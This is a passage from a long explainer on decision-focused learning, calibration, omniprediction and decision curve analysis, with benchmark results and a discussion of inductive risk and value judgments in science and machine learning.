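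The alternative is decision-focused learning, which trains the predictor on the quality of the solver's decisions. For route choice, its best-known loss, from the "smart predict, then optimize" method, is the true travel time of the chosen route minus that of the fastest one. Suppose two routes take 30 and 28 minutes. Predictions of 29 and 30 minutes are close, but they lead the solver to choose the slower route, so the loss is 2. The loss would be 0 for predictions of 60 and 40 minutes, which are far less accurate but still lead it to choose the faster route.

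Mo Liu's tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) shows how training on the cost of decisions helps a misspecified model. In its example, a driver chooses between a route with a fixed cost and one whose cost depends on a measure of travel conditions. The driver should switch routes when the measure reaches about 1. The straight line that best fits the data puts the switch at about 4, because it also has to fit many observations far from the switching point. A line that fits worse overall puts the switch in the right place.

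A decision-trained model's predictions may be useless for anything except the decision it was trained on. Doubling every predicted travel time leaves the best route unchanged, so a loss based only on the chosen route doesn't penalize the error. A dispatcher couldn't rely on those times to tell customers when a parcel will arrive.

When costs add up, as on a route, the solver needs only accurate average travel times to find the route with the lowest expected time. But the shop in the earlier example also needs to know how widely demand varies, and with several interacting products it may need the probabilities of many combinations of demand. Liu notes that estimating a full distribution and then optimising over it can be computationally intractable. In such problems, applying costs at decision time requires the model to predict much more than a single calibrated probability.

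Training on decisions is also computationally difficult because a small change in a predicted time usually leaves the route unchanged. The loss is therefore flat almost everywhere and jumps where the route changes. Training algorithms use the slope of the loss to adjust the model, so researchers replace the loss with a smoother approximation. SPO+ is the approximation usually used for comparison, but it requires running the solver for every example in every pass through the data, which means 40,000 runs for 400 examples and 100 passes.

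### Results from benchmarks and a field trial

Geng, Ruan and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary training with ten decision-focused methods in *Benchmarking PtO and PnO Methods in the Predictive Combinatorial Optimization Regime*, and concluded that decision-focused methods did better on 7 of 8 problems. The table shows results from the paper's first version, *There is No Silver Bullet* (2023). Regret is a percentage of the best possible result, except for investments, which have their own unit.

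| Problem | Ordinary training | Best decision-focused method | Worst decision-focused method | Methods that beat ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing items, artificial data | 6.6 | 6.0 | 31.9 | 4 of 10 |
| Packing items, energy data | 8.7 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 4 of 10 |
| Scheduling machines by energy price | 1.8 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5 of 9 |
| Dividing an advertising budget | 20.3 | 5.6 | 69.7 | 5 of 9 |
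| Picking the most valuable items | 0.11 | 0.17 | 160.4 | 0 of 9 |
| Matching pairs | 93.0 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 9 of 10 |
| Choosing investments | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2 of 10 |

The main result compares ordinary training with the best other method on each problem, and no single method was best throughout. SPO+ had the lowest regret on the advertising budget but failed completely at picking the most valuable items. The decision-focused methods beat ordinary training in only 29 of the 67 comparisons in the table, so an engineer who picked one at random would more often than not have done worse than with ordinary training.

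Training on decisions can produce a large gain, as it did on the advertising budget. SPO+ took nearly 400 times as long per pass as ordinary training. Most of the other gains were small, and in the matching problem every method was far from the best possible result. On the eighth problem, which used a financial company's advertising records, the best method raised the measured benefit from 0.069 to 0.135, but there were only 6 test cases.

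Ordinary training did best on only one problem, picking the most valuable items. The values followed a cubic curve, which even a small neural network can fit closely, so there was probably little misspecification for the other methods to compensate for.

Geng and colleagues also trained models to pack items into a knapsack with a capacity of 30 and tested them with capacities of 60 and 90. Several decision-focused models got worse when the capacity changed. Combining approaches looked more promising, since training first for accurate predictions and then for decisions improved the results of one of the weaker methods on 4 of the 7 problems and of another on 5.

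#### A trial with mothers in India

The strongest evidence from practice comes from a health programme in India that sends recorded messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and health workers can call only a few of them each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses details such as age, education and income to predict how each woman's listening will change with and without a call, then ranks the women by how much a call is likely to help.

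In a randomised trial, researchers divided 9,000 women into three equal groups. One group received no calls. In the other two, health workers called 300 women a week for six weeks, choosing them with the same kind of predictive model, trained differently for each group. Calls based on the model with ordinary training prevented 10% of the drop in listening seen in the group without calls, and calls based on the model with decision-focused training prevented 31%.

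This large difference comes from real decisions rather than simulations. The model had only a few personal details about each woman, so it probably missed many of her reasons for not listening. But results vary between trials. In an earlier trial with 23,003 women, a system with ordinary training reduced the drop by 32%, about as much as decision-focused training did later. Verma and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference between the two kinds of training.

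#### Work in 2026

Much of the work in 2026 aims to reduce the computation that decision-focused learning needs. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* (Schutte, Berden and colleagues, 2026) modifies ordinary regression losses instead of running the solver throughout training. For example, overestimating the value of an item that belongs in the best selection does no harm, so the loss penalises only underestimates for such items. The method also rescales the predictions so that only their relative sizes matter, and this change helped most.

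If the best decisions for the training examples are already known, their method needs at most one extra solver run per example. One version did about as well as SPO+ on small packing, routing and travelling-salesperson problems, and the researchers could apply the approach to tours of 1,000 stops. It did poorly when choosing among 500 or 1,000 houses to buy within a budget. They suspect this was because a single shared model predicted each house's value separately.

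*Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) replaces the solver during training with a neural network trained to produce good decisions. The predictor then learns from that network's decisions. This saves time, but Liu warns that errors in such a substitute feed back into training.

*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) tests the effect of misspecification more directly. In simulated transport problems, the researchers fitted linear models while making the true costs increasingly nonlinear. Every method's decisions got worse, but the decline was slowest for the method trained on the exact decision rule it would later use. A similar method trained without that rule made more accurate predictions but no better decisions.

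### Do large neural networks escape the problem?

A large network can represent both distinctions in the hospital example. With enough data and training, it would learn both from log loss, and including error costs in training would not help. This fits the comparison on nine business data sets, in which only logistic regression gained from including costs in training once the ordinary model had a suitable threshold.

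Neither the theorems nor the benchmark by Geng and colleagues establishes which approach works better for large networks. The 2023 proof shows that applying costs at decision time works better when the model is correct, but it excludes over-parameterised models, in which many different parameter values lead to the same decisions. Large networks are usually over-parameterised. The benchmark's networks had only two layers of 32 units.

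A large network can also behave like a limited one if it has too little data or if engineers stop training early. It may have learned to separate the clear cases first, because that reduces log loss more, and learned little about the borderline ones. Training on costs would focus it on the borderline cases sooner but would also use less information from each example, which is a disadvantage when data are scarce. Which effect is larger depends on the problem.

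Neither approach can make up for missing information. If nothing in an X-ray distinguishes a patient at 2% from one at 18%, then 10% is the correct probability for both, given that X-ray. To tell them apart, the hospital would need more information, such as a blood test.

Training on error costs can help most when a model has to be small, such as a score that a doctor works out at the bedside or a program that runs on a cheap phone, provided that the cost ratio is unlikely to change. If engineers can use a larger model, they can check whether misspecification is the problem by training both sizes with and without costs in the loss, then comparing the cost of decisions on new cases. If the advantage of training on costs disappears with the larger model, the smaller one was probably too rigid.

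## Can one set of probabilities serve people who weigh errors differently?

The main argument for applying error costs at decision time is that one set of probabilities can serve hospitals that assign different costs, or one hospital that later changes its own. Real models only approximate the true probabilities, so the argument depends on how close the approximation has to be.

### What calibration protects against

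When a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% probability of illness, about 20% of them are ill, so a hospital with any cost table can correctly work out the average cost of treating them or leaving them untreated. The same is true for every other probability the model gives. Verma and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on learning from several populations, restate a proof by Noarov and Roth that acting on calibrated probabilities is optimal on average, whatever the costs, meaning that no other rule using only the model's output would do better.

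The hospital is therefore safe from systematic loss, but it may gain nothing, since a model that gives everyone the average rate is also calibrated. A calibrated model can also miss differences between kinds of patients. Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance of illness for 500 younger patients, of whom 8% are ill, and for 500 older ones, of whom 32% are ill. The model is calibrated overall. But a clinic that sees only the younger patients and has a threshold of 10% would treat them all, at an average cost of 0.92 per patient, although leaving them untreated would cost 0.72.

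*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* gives a possible example from intensive care. In a public sample of patient records, the APACHE IV mortality score ranked Black patients by risk better than it ranked white patients, but its probabilities were nearly calibrated for white patients and badly miscalibrated for Black patients. The sample was too small to show that this pattern holds more widely.

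Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a stricter standard that requires calibration within each of many overlapping subgroups. A model shared between hospitals doesn't automatically meet it. Verma and colleagues studied models trained to minimize the loss for whichever population fares worst. The ideal model of this kind is calibrated for the hardest population to predict, but in the others, events given a 20% probability may happen more or less often than that.

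### Decision calibration

Calibration becomes much harder when there are more than two outcomes. A model that distinguishes seven skin conditions gives each patient a list of seven probabilities, and checking full calibration requires finding many patients with the same list. The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, reduce the requirement by ignoring errors that couldn't affect a decision. They start from a family of cost tables, such as all those with two actions. A model has decision calibration for that family if, for every cost table and every decision rule that is best under some table in the family,

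average cost computed from the model's probabilities = average cost that actually results.

Suppose a clinic removes some moles and leaves 900 in place, and the model's melanoma probabilities for those 900 add up to 9. Decision calibration requires that about 9 of them are melanomas. The same must hold for a clinic that weighs errors differently and so leaves a different set of moles. Each clinic can then predict its total loss from errors before it knows the outcomes, and none would do better by using another clinic's rule for choosing which moles to remove.

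To recalibrate a model this way, an algorithm searches for the decision rule under which predictions and outcomes differ most. It shifts the probabilities in each action's group by that group's average error, then searches again. The amount of data required grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and conditions, but computation is harder. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions, and Zhao and colleagues use a smoother approximation in practice.

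Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a skin-lesion classifier with about 90% accuracy, using 500 random cost tables with three actions. About five rounds of correction narrowed the gap between predicted and actual costs but lowered the cost of the decisions only slightly. The benefits were smaller for a photograph classifier with 1,000 categories. They also warn that the guarantee covers averages over many patients, so a clinic can't promise any individual that the expected cost of their treatment is low.

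### Omniprediction

A model with decision calibration can still be uninformative. Making nearly the best possible decisions for every user is a far more demanding goal. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) show that it is comparable in difficulty to estimating every patient's true probability. In the worst case, a model with ten inputs would need about 4,000 times as much data to halve its error.

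Omniprediction is a compromise between these standards. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, compare a predictor *f* with a class of simpler models, such as all short scoring formulas. The predictor is an omnipredictor for a family of losses if, for every loss in the family, some rule *k* converts its outputs into actions so that

average loss of *k*(*f*) ≤ average loss of the best simple model for that loss + *δ*,

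where *δ* is a small tolerance. The best simple model can be different for each loss, but *f* stays the same. The rule *k* is essentially what a user would do with true probabilities, such as comparing them with a threshold.

For example, health officials might use one infection model to decide who may go for a walk and who may work in a nursing home. An omnipredictor would do about as well on each decision as the best simple model trained for that decision alone.

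Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Gopalan and colleagues use an example much like the fan-shaped data of Buja and colleagues, in which the best dividing line changes direction with the cost ratio. Recalibrating a model built for one ratio can't change the line's direction, so an omnipredictor must be more flexible than the models it is compared with. It would also have to be more flexible than the hospital model that could make only one further split. It would need both splits, because it must match the split of borderline patients at a threshold of 0.10 and the split of clear cases at 0.70.

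Gopalan and colleagues build omnipredictors through a form of multicalibration. An algorithm divides patients into groups until, within each group, no simple model's output is noticeably correlated with illness. It then uses each group's rate of illness as the predicted probability for every patient in it. Because the simple models are of little use for distinguishing patients within a group, a hospital with any cost ratio loses little by treating the whole group alike. The proof covers convex losses that don't change too abruptly, including the expected-cost loss at any fixed ratio. With a wider set of checks, the guarantee also holds within chosen subgroups.

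#### What omniprediction costs

Gibbs and Tibshirani show that multicalibration requires more data than omniprediction. For two outcomes, they give a method that works for every bounded proper loss, and therefore for every user who acts on the stated probability. Its error shrinks as fast as if the model were trained for a single loss, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 4 times as much data. Halving it through multicalibration can take more than 5 times as much.

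Their method starts by building error costs into training. Engineers train a separate classifier for each of many thresholds, then merge the classifiers into one set of probabilities. Sometimes the classifiers contradict each other. For one group of patients, the 10% classifier might put the risk below 10% while the 20% classifier puts it above 20%. The algorithm then calculates what share of these patients were ill. If 15% were, it gives them a probability between 10% and 20%. The finished model works at any threshold, but training it takes many classifiers instead of one.

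Omniprediction can require far more data when there are more than two outcomes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) describes an earlier general method that, with three outcomes, would need about 16,000 times as much data to halve the error. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) gives algorithms for several outcomes that are computationally efficient whenever the underlying learning problem can be solved efficiently.

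*Panprediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to losses measured on overlapping subgroups. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) studies forecasts made one at a time as cases arrive, and covers a broad class of losses that includes log loss and the Brier score. It also contains an impossibility result for the class of all bounded proper losses. Those losses can jump at any threshold, so no fixed list of thresholds can represent them all.

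### U-calibration

A weather service publishes forecasts without knowing who will use them or what errors will cost those users. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) measures how badly such forecasts could serve any user. It compares the forecasts with the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, under every proper scoring rule with values between −1 and 1. The U-calibration error is the largest amount by which the forecasts do worse. Each user's costs correspond to one of these rules, so a low error means no user loses much by trusting the forecasts instead of the base rate.

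A good Brier score doesn't guarantee that a forecast will serve people who weigh errors differently. Suppose 50 of 100 patients are ill. One forecaster gives every patient either 0% or 100% and is right for 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy. A second gives everyone 50%. The first has the better Brier score, 0.20 against 0.25. But suppose a hospital assigns a cost of 9 to a missed case and 1 to a false alarm. If it followed the first forecaster, it would miss 10 cases and raise 10 false alarms, at a total cost of 100. If it followed the second, it would treat everyone and raise 50 false alarms, at a total cost of 50. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper scoring rule has the same weakness.

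Calibration protects all users. If utilities lie between −1 and 1, a user's total loss relative to the base rate is at most 4 times the total calibration error. But calibration is stricter than necessary. Suppose a forecaster who correctly says 50% every time starts nudging each forecast by a different tiny amount in the right direction. Each number now appears only once and is compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1, so the calibration error jumps from zero to nearly 0.5 per forecast, even though no user is noticeably worse off.

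Aiming for U-calibration directly also gives better guarantees. Leaving constants aside, Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm limits the total error over a million forecasts to about 1,000, while a standard method for full calibration limits it to about 10,000. The order of magnitude of data their algorithm needs is no higher than for one built for a single known user. However, U-calibration error is measured only against the base rate, so a forecast with low error may still be uninformative.

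### Net benefit and decision curves

These guarantees don't tell a hospital which of two finished models to buy. Vickers and Elkin proposed decision curve analysis for this purpose in 2006. It uses a quantity called net benefit, which credits a model for the sick patients it catches and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by their relative harm. At a threshold *t*,

net benefit = (true positives / patients) − (false positives / patients) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

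At a threshold of 0.10, the last factor is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel the benefit of one caught case. The table applies the formula to the two earlier models, which single out the same 100 of 1,000 patients. One model gives those patients a 20% probability of being ill, and the other gives them 8%. Twenty of the 100 are ill, as are 10 of the other 900. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

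| Threshold | Cost ratio | Model that outputs 20% | Model that outputs 8% | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 to 1 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 10.2 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | −21.1 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 11.1 | 0 | −77.8 |
| 15% | 5.7 to 1 | 5.9 | 0 | −141.2 |

The figures are per 1,000 patients. At a threshold of 10%, using the calibrated model is worth as much as catching 11 more cases with no false alarms. A decision curve plots such figures against the threshold. Here it would show that the two models are equally useful to doctors with thresholds of 2% or 5%, but the miscalibrated one is useless at 10% or 15%.

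#### Scores for a range of cost ratios

When two decision curves cross, a single score over the relevant range can help. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, offer versions of the Brier score and log loss that count only thresholds between two limits, *a* and *b*. To compute the bounded Brier score, they replace any prediction below *a* with *a* and any above *b* with *b*, then take the ordinary Brier score. They subtract the score that the outcomes themselves would get if used as predictions and limited to the same range, then divide the difference by *b* − *a*.

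For thresholds from 5% to 20%, the model that outputs 20% scores 0.038 and the one that outputs 8% scores 0.047, a difference of 20%. Their ordinary Brier scores differ by only 5%, because the ordinary score puts most of its weight on thresholds no doctor here would use.

Assel and colleagues argued that the Brier score is unsuitable for clinical use because it can't be focused on relevant thresholds. Flores and colleagues reanalysed Assel's examples and found that bounded Brier scores gave much the same ranking of models as net benefit at a 5% threshold. The rankings differed only where net benefit varied a lot across thresholds.

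Averaging over thresholds still requires a value judgment. Averaging net benefit gives a caught cancer the same value for every patient. The Brier score instead fixes the harm of a missed cancer and varies the harm of overtreatment. Flores and colleagues think this better describes patients who all want to survive but differ in how much they mind the side effects.

Few researchers use the Brier score or log loss. Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy, which counts both errors equally, was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and AUC was the most common at the third, which specialises in health. The Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers and log loss in fewer than 5%.

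### Why expected calibration error can't rank models

Many researchers summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins, such as 20% to 30%, and average the gaps between the mean prediction and the observed rate in each bin. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) prove that no weighting of cost ratios makes ECE rank models by the value of the decisions they lead to. This holds for any family of decisions, such as whether to treat each patient, whose total value is a sum over individual cases.

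The reason is that the effect of changing one patient's prediction on ECE depends on what happened to other patients. Suppose ten patients are each given a 20% probability of illness and three of them are ill, so the gap between the average prediction and the actual rate is 10 percentage points. Raising the prediction for one of the healthy patients to 25% narrows the gap to 9.5 points, so ECE improves. If only two of the ten were ill, the same change would make ECE worse. But raising a healthy patient's probability can never lead to a better decision about that patient.

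This is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that a small calibration error limits how much a user can lose compared with using the base rate. A small error doesn't show which of two models is more useful, though.

Schneider and colleagues recommend scores that, much like the bounded scores, average decision value over plausible costs. They tested several measures on real data about wind-farm operators, who must decide a day ahead whether to offer electricity for sale. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a measure ranks models exactly as profits do, ECE had a median of −0.24 and log loss −0.16. The recommended scores reached only 0.16, and their ranges across repeated tests included zero, so even they were weak guides to profit. The wind-farm problem also differed from the ones these scores were designed for. No single score suits every decision, and Schneider and colleagues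 advise using several.

### When the disease becomes rarer

A calibrated model can become miscalibrated when the population changes. Suppose the share of the hospital's patients who have pneumonia falls from 3% to 1%, while sick and healthy patients' X-rays look the same as before. The model still gives a 20% chance of pneumonia to about one in twelve healthy patients and two in three sick ones, but only about 7.5% of the patients given that 20% now have pneumonia. If the hospital treats patients whose risk is above 10%, it should stop treating this group, but it won't unless someone corrects the model's outputs.

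Bayes' rule, which describes how to update probabilities, provides the correction:

new odds = old odds × (new odds of disease in the population / old odds of disease in the population).

Here the factor is (1/99) / (3/97), or about 0.33, which turns 20% into 7.5%. The hospital needs to know the new rate of pneumonia but doesn't have to retrain the model. The same factor works on a model trained with a weight of 9, if its outputs reflect the full weight, but not on a model that outputs only zeros and ones.

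The correction is right only if sick patients and healthy patients each look the same as before, an assumption known as label shift. Suppose instead that pneumonia became rarer because the hospital now sees more young people, and that the model already takes age into account. Patients with the same X-ray and age are as likely to be ill as before, so the old probabilities are still correct and multiplying the odds by 0.33 would make them wrong. If a new X-ray machine changes how the images look, neither approach is reliable, and engineers need recent cases with known outcomes to recalibrate or retrain the model. Engineers can't tell which of these has happened from the fall from 3% to 1% alone.

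A hospital may also not know how common the disease will be. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proposes a score that fixes the cost ratio and averages net benefit over a range of possible rates, assuming label shift. The range also determines which of the model's outputs have to be accurate. If pneumonia could affect anywhere from 1% to 6% of patients, a 10% threshold on the corrected probability corresponds to original outputs between about 5% and 25%. Errors entirely above or below that band would not change any treatment decision at that cost ratio, though they could matter to a hospital with a different one.

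## Can the builders of a model leave value judgments to its users?

If hospitals with different cost ratios can share one set of probabilities, the model's builders can seemingly deal only with facts and leave all judgments about harm to doctors. Philosophers of science debated a similar division of labour between scientists and the public in the 1950s, and some later philosophers have applied the same arguments to machine learning. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can produce a probability without first deciding which errors matter.

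### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. Older arguments that science involves value judgments pointed to scientists' choice of problems or to their personal biases. Critics replied that choosing a problem comes before the science, and that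 good scientists try to keep their biases out of it. That reply doesn't answer Rudner's argument, which concerns how scientists accept and reject hypotheses.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued instead that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The hypothesis that the batch is safe doesn't specify either use, so a scientist who has to accept or reject it has no single cost of error to consider.

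Suppose tests leave a 1% chance that the batch contains active virus. If the doctor thinks using a bad batch is 999 times as bad as discarding a good one, the threshold for discarding it is 0.1%, so the doctor should discard it. If the vet's ratio is 19 to 1, the threshold is 5%, so the vet should use it. No single verdict suits both, and Jeffrey pointed out that always applying the strictest standard wouldn't help, because it would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. He thought the scientist could either report the 1% and let the doctor and the vet decide, or make a separate decision for each of them. In machine learning, the first option corresponds to applying error costs at decision time, and the second to training a separate model for each cost ratio.

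Scientists who use a fixed cut-off may not know which error costs it implies. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, connect the two using signal detection theory, a standard method for setting cut-offs on test scores. They note that philosophers had paid little attention to how common a disease is. For example, if a laboratory sets its cut-off by the Youden index, the implied cost ratio is 9 to 1 where 10% of patients have the disease and 99 to 1 where 1% have it. The laboratory may have chosen the cut-off out of habit, without considering whether either ratio was appropriate.

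Jeffrey admitted that his view had great difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probability, and such a theory would be hard to apply even if it existed. His view also doesn't resemble science as people know it, since electrodynamics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probabilities.

### How accurate does a probability have to be?

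Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who concludes that a hypothesis has a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that its probability is *p*. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. But he considered the objection one of the most serious to his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it. In a footnote he mentioned the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose theory treated the probability of a hypothesis as a matter of logic. Even under that theory, someone has to choose the function that turns evidence into probabilities, and Carnap called this a practical decision.

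For a trained model, one can calculate how much Rudner's objection matters. Training produces probabilities without anyone accepting them, but someone has to decide that they are accurate enough for the model's release. Suppose the model's probabilities may be up to 2 percentage points too low, and a hospital has a threshold of *t*. If it leaves a patient untreated whose true probability *p* is above *t*, the extra cost, counted in needless treatments, is

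[(1 − *t*)/*t*] × *p* − (1 − *p*) = *p*/*t* − 1.

For a hospital with threshold *t*, the true probability can be at most *t* + 0.02, so the extra harm is at most 0.02/*t*. This limit is 0.04 at a threshold of 50%, 0.2 at 10% and 2 at 1%. The same inaccuracy can therefore do 50 times as much harm at one hospital as at another, so builders who call the model accurate enough are making a judgment about who will use it.

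Rudner was right that reporting probabilities doesn't eliminate value judgments, but the judgment that remains is smaller. If engineers halve the largest error in the model's probabilities, they also halve the most harm that error can cause at any threshold. But when a model outputs only "treat" or "don't treat", greater accuracy won't help a hospital that disagrees with the cost ratio behind those outputs.

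### Choices made earlier in research

The philosopher Carl Hempel used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists also run this risk when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. The public can't weigh these earlier risks because it never hears about them. In Douglas's view, values don't count as evidence, but they should influence which mistakes scientists take most care to avoid.

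Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, one of a group of pollutants, for two years and then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Pathologists re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree on how to classify the growths, so they voted. Their count led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxins.

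A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless may expose the public to a dangerous chemical, while one who treats them all as cancer may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats had received dioxin might have helped, because a pathologist's leaning would then have affected treated and untreated rats alike. But the slides from rats given the two highest doses also showed liver damage, so pathologists could recognise them.

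#### Can careful wording remove these judgments?

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can avoid such choices by stating their results more cautiously. He wants democratic institutions, not experts, to set society's goals. Scientists who don't know how to read an ambiguous slide can report a range of tumour counts. They can also repeat the analysis under different assumptions and publish all the results. Jeffrey had relied on probabilities, but Betz also allows weaker statements, such as that an outcome is possible. His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors, which distinguishes six levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, authors report only that scientists understand a process poorly, and at the highest they give a full probability distribution.

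In a 2009 book, Douglas objected that a statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, and that someone has to judge whether this matters. Betz replies that scientists can weaken a statement until it is as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic, which policymakers can safely take for granted.

But a very cautious statement may be useless. A patient's risk of pneumonia is certain to be between 0% and 100%, but a hospital can't base a decision on that. A range of 5% to 30% is more useful but more likely to be wrong, so builders still have to decide how much certainty to give up for a narrower range. Publishing results for every set of assumptions also soon becomes impractical, since with three options for each of six choices, builders would have to train 729 models. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the resources to find and test every uncertainty, but thinks they should come as close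 to the ideal as they can.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), argues that scientific advisers can't avoid value judgments in practice, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. For example, an expert whose knowledge falls between two of the IPCC's uncertainty levels has to choose one, and so has to decide whether it would be worse to overstate or understate what they know.

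Dressel concludes in *Inductive risk* (2022) that a perfect scientist could avoid value judgments but sometimes ought to make them anyway. He thinks scientists' values wrongly restrict other people when they rule out, without those people's consent, options they might want. By this standard, a model that outputs only zeros and ones, based on an error-cost ratio of 9 to 1, wrongly restricts a hospital that prefers 4 to 1, unless the hospital agreed to the ratio.

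### The same dispute in machine learning

The biostatistician Frank Harrell takes much the same position as Jeffrey. Harrell (2017), in *Classification vs. Prediction*, writes that classification "usurps the decision maker in specifying costs of wrong decisions". He would rather hear the probability of rain and decide for himself whether to carry an umbrella. Doctors often say they need a yes or a no because they have to act, but Harrell answers that they can often order another test, or start a drug at a low dose and adjust it later. If they do need a yes or a no, he thinks they should decide when they see the patient and know what is at stake. A probability also gives them the chance of error: if a patient has a 10% probability of disease, a doctor who withholds treatment has a 10% chance of making a mistake. Harrell accepts plain classifiers for tasks such as recognising letters, where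 almost every case has one clear answer.

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that the training data are compatible with many models, so builders have to make choices that the data don't settle, including how much each error costs. In his example, a bank sorts loan applicants into low-risk and high-risk customers. A bank willing to take risks will consider it worse to refuse a good customer, while a cautious bank will consider it worse to lend to a bad one. Training with these costs produces a different model for each bank.

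The example doesn't show that builders have to set the costs. Karaca's model learns its threshold during training and outputs only "accept" or "reject", but he grants in a footnote that classifiers can also output probabilities. Both banks could then use the same probabilities with different thresholds. His argument is more convincing for a model too simple to learn every difference between customers, because the costs then affect which differences it should learn. Even then, the builders wouldn't have to impose their own values. Karaca expects them to use the bank's and recommends that they work with the intended users.

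Karaca does leave one part of the work free of value judgments, which is measuring how well a model fits the test data. He also thinks that builders can choose the measure on purely factual grounds, and he favours the F1 score when one class is rare. But this choice can bring in a cost ratio. The F1 score combines the share of sick patients that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct:

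F1 = 2 × true positives / (sick patients + alarms).

In a large data set, raising an alarm for one more patient with probability *p* adds an average of 2*p* to F1's numerator and 1 to its denominator. This improves F1 only if *p* is more than half its current value. A hospital that chooses the threshold with the highest F1 therefore sets it at half that score. If the best F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 40%, which implies a cost ratio of 1.5 to 1. If the best F1 is 0.2, the threshold is 10%, which implies 9 to 1. The hospital's cost ratio would then depend on how well its model works rather than on how much harm a missed case does.

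#### Are values part of the algorithm itself?

In 2024 the philosopher Johnson argued that values are part of how learning algorithms operate, even apart from biased data and biased engineers. Sterkenburg examines her argument in *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025). Past cases never fully determine what to predict about new ones, so every algorithm needs further assumptions, such as a preference for simple patterns. Johnson denies that anyone can cleanly separate scientific reasons for these assumptions from social and political ones. One of her examples is a sleeping drug whose trials ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, so women took doses that were too high. Assuming that everyone's body works like a man's was simpler, but it also reflected men's privileged position in society.

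Johnson also argues, like Rudner, that a program's designers have to consider how much harm its errors would do. A program that detects people can be allowed more mistakes if it turns on an office light than if it helps a car avoid collisions. Using probabilities largely answers this argument, because the light and the car can apply different thresholds to the same output. It doesn't answer the argument about the sleeping drug, since no threshold can recover a difference that the model leaves out.

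Sterkenburg thinks some arguments of this kind are too quick, because engineers can have good scientific reasons for a choice even when the data don't settle it. He also asks what it means for a choice to involve values. If it means only that values led to the choice or that the choice affects people, it is true of any model with a practical use and tells us little. He therefore distinguishes the reasons that motivate a choice from those that justify it. For example, a company might choose a small model to save money, but defend the choice by arguing that small models predict better from limited data. That argument could be correct even though it wasn't the company's motive. Sterkenburg still agrees with Johnson that designing a working algorithm inevitably involves some value judgments.

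### Six choices behind a probability

Before a pneumonia model outputs a probability, its builders choose the label, the data, the features, the model's form, the loss and when to stop training. Training for probabilities removes some of the value judgments in these choices, reduces others, and only moves others to where doctors are less likely to notice them.

#### The label

Suppose seven radiologists read every X-ray in the archive. In one group of similar patients, a majority of the radiologists see pneumonia on 8% of the X-rays, and at least one sees it on 14%. A model trained on majority-vote labels will learn to give these patients a probability of 8%, while a model trained on labels that require only one vote will give them 14%. Both models are calibrated against their own labels, but a hospital with a treatment threshold of 10% would treat these patients only if it used the second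 model. With the first, it would treat them only if its cost ratio were above 11.5 to 1.

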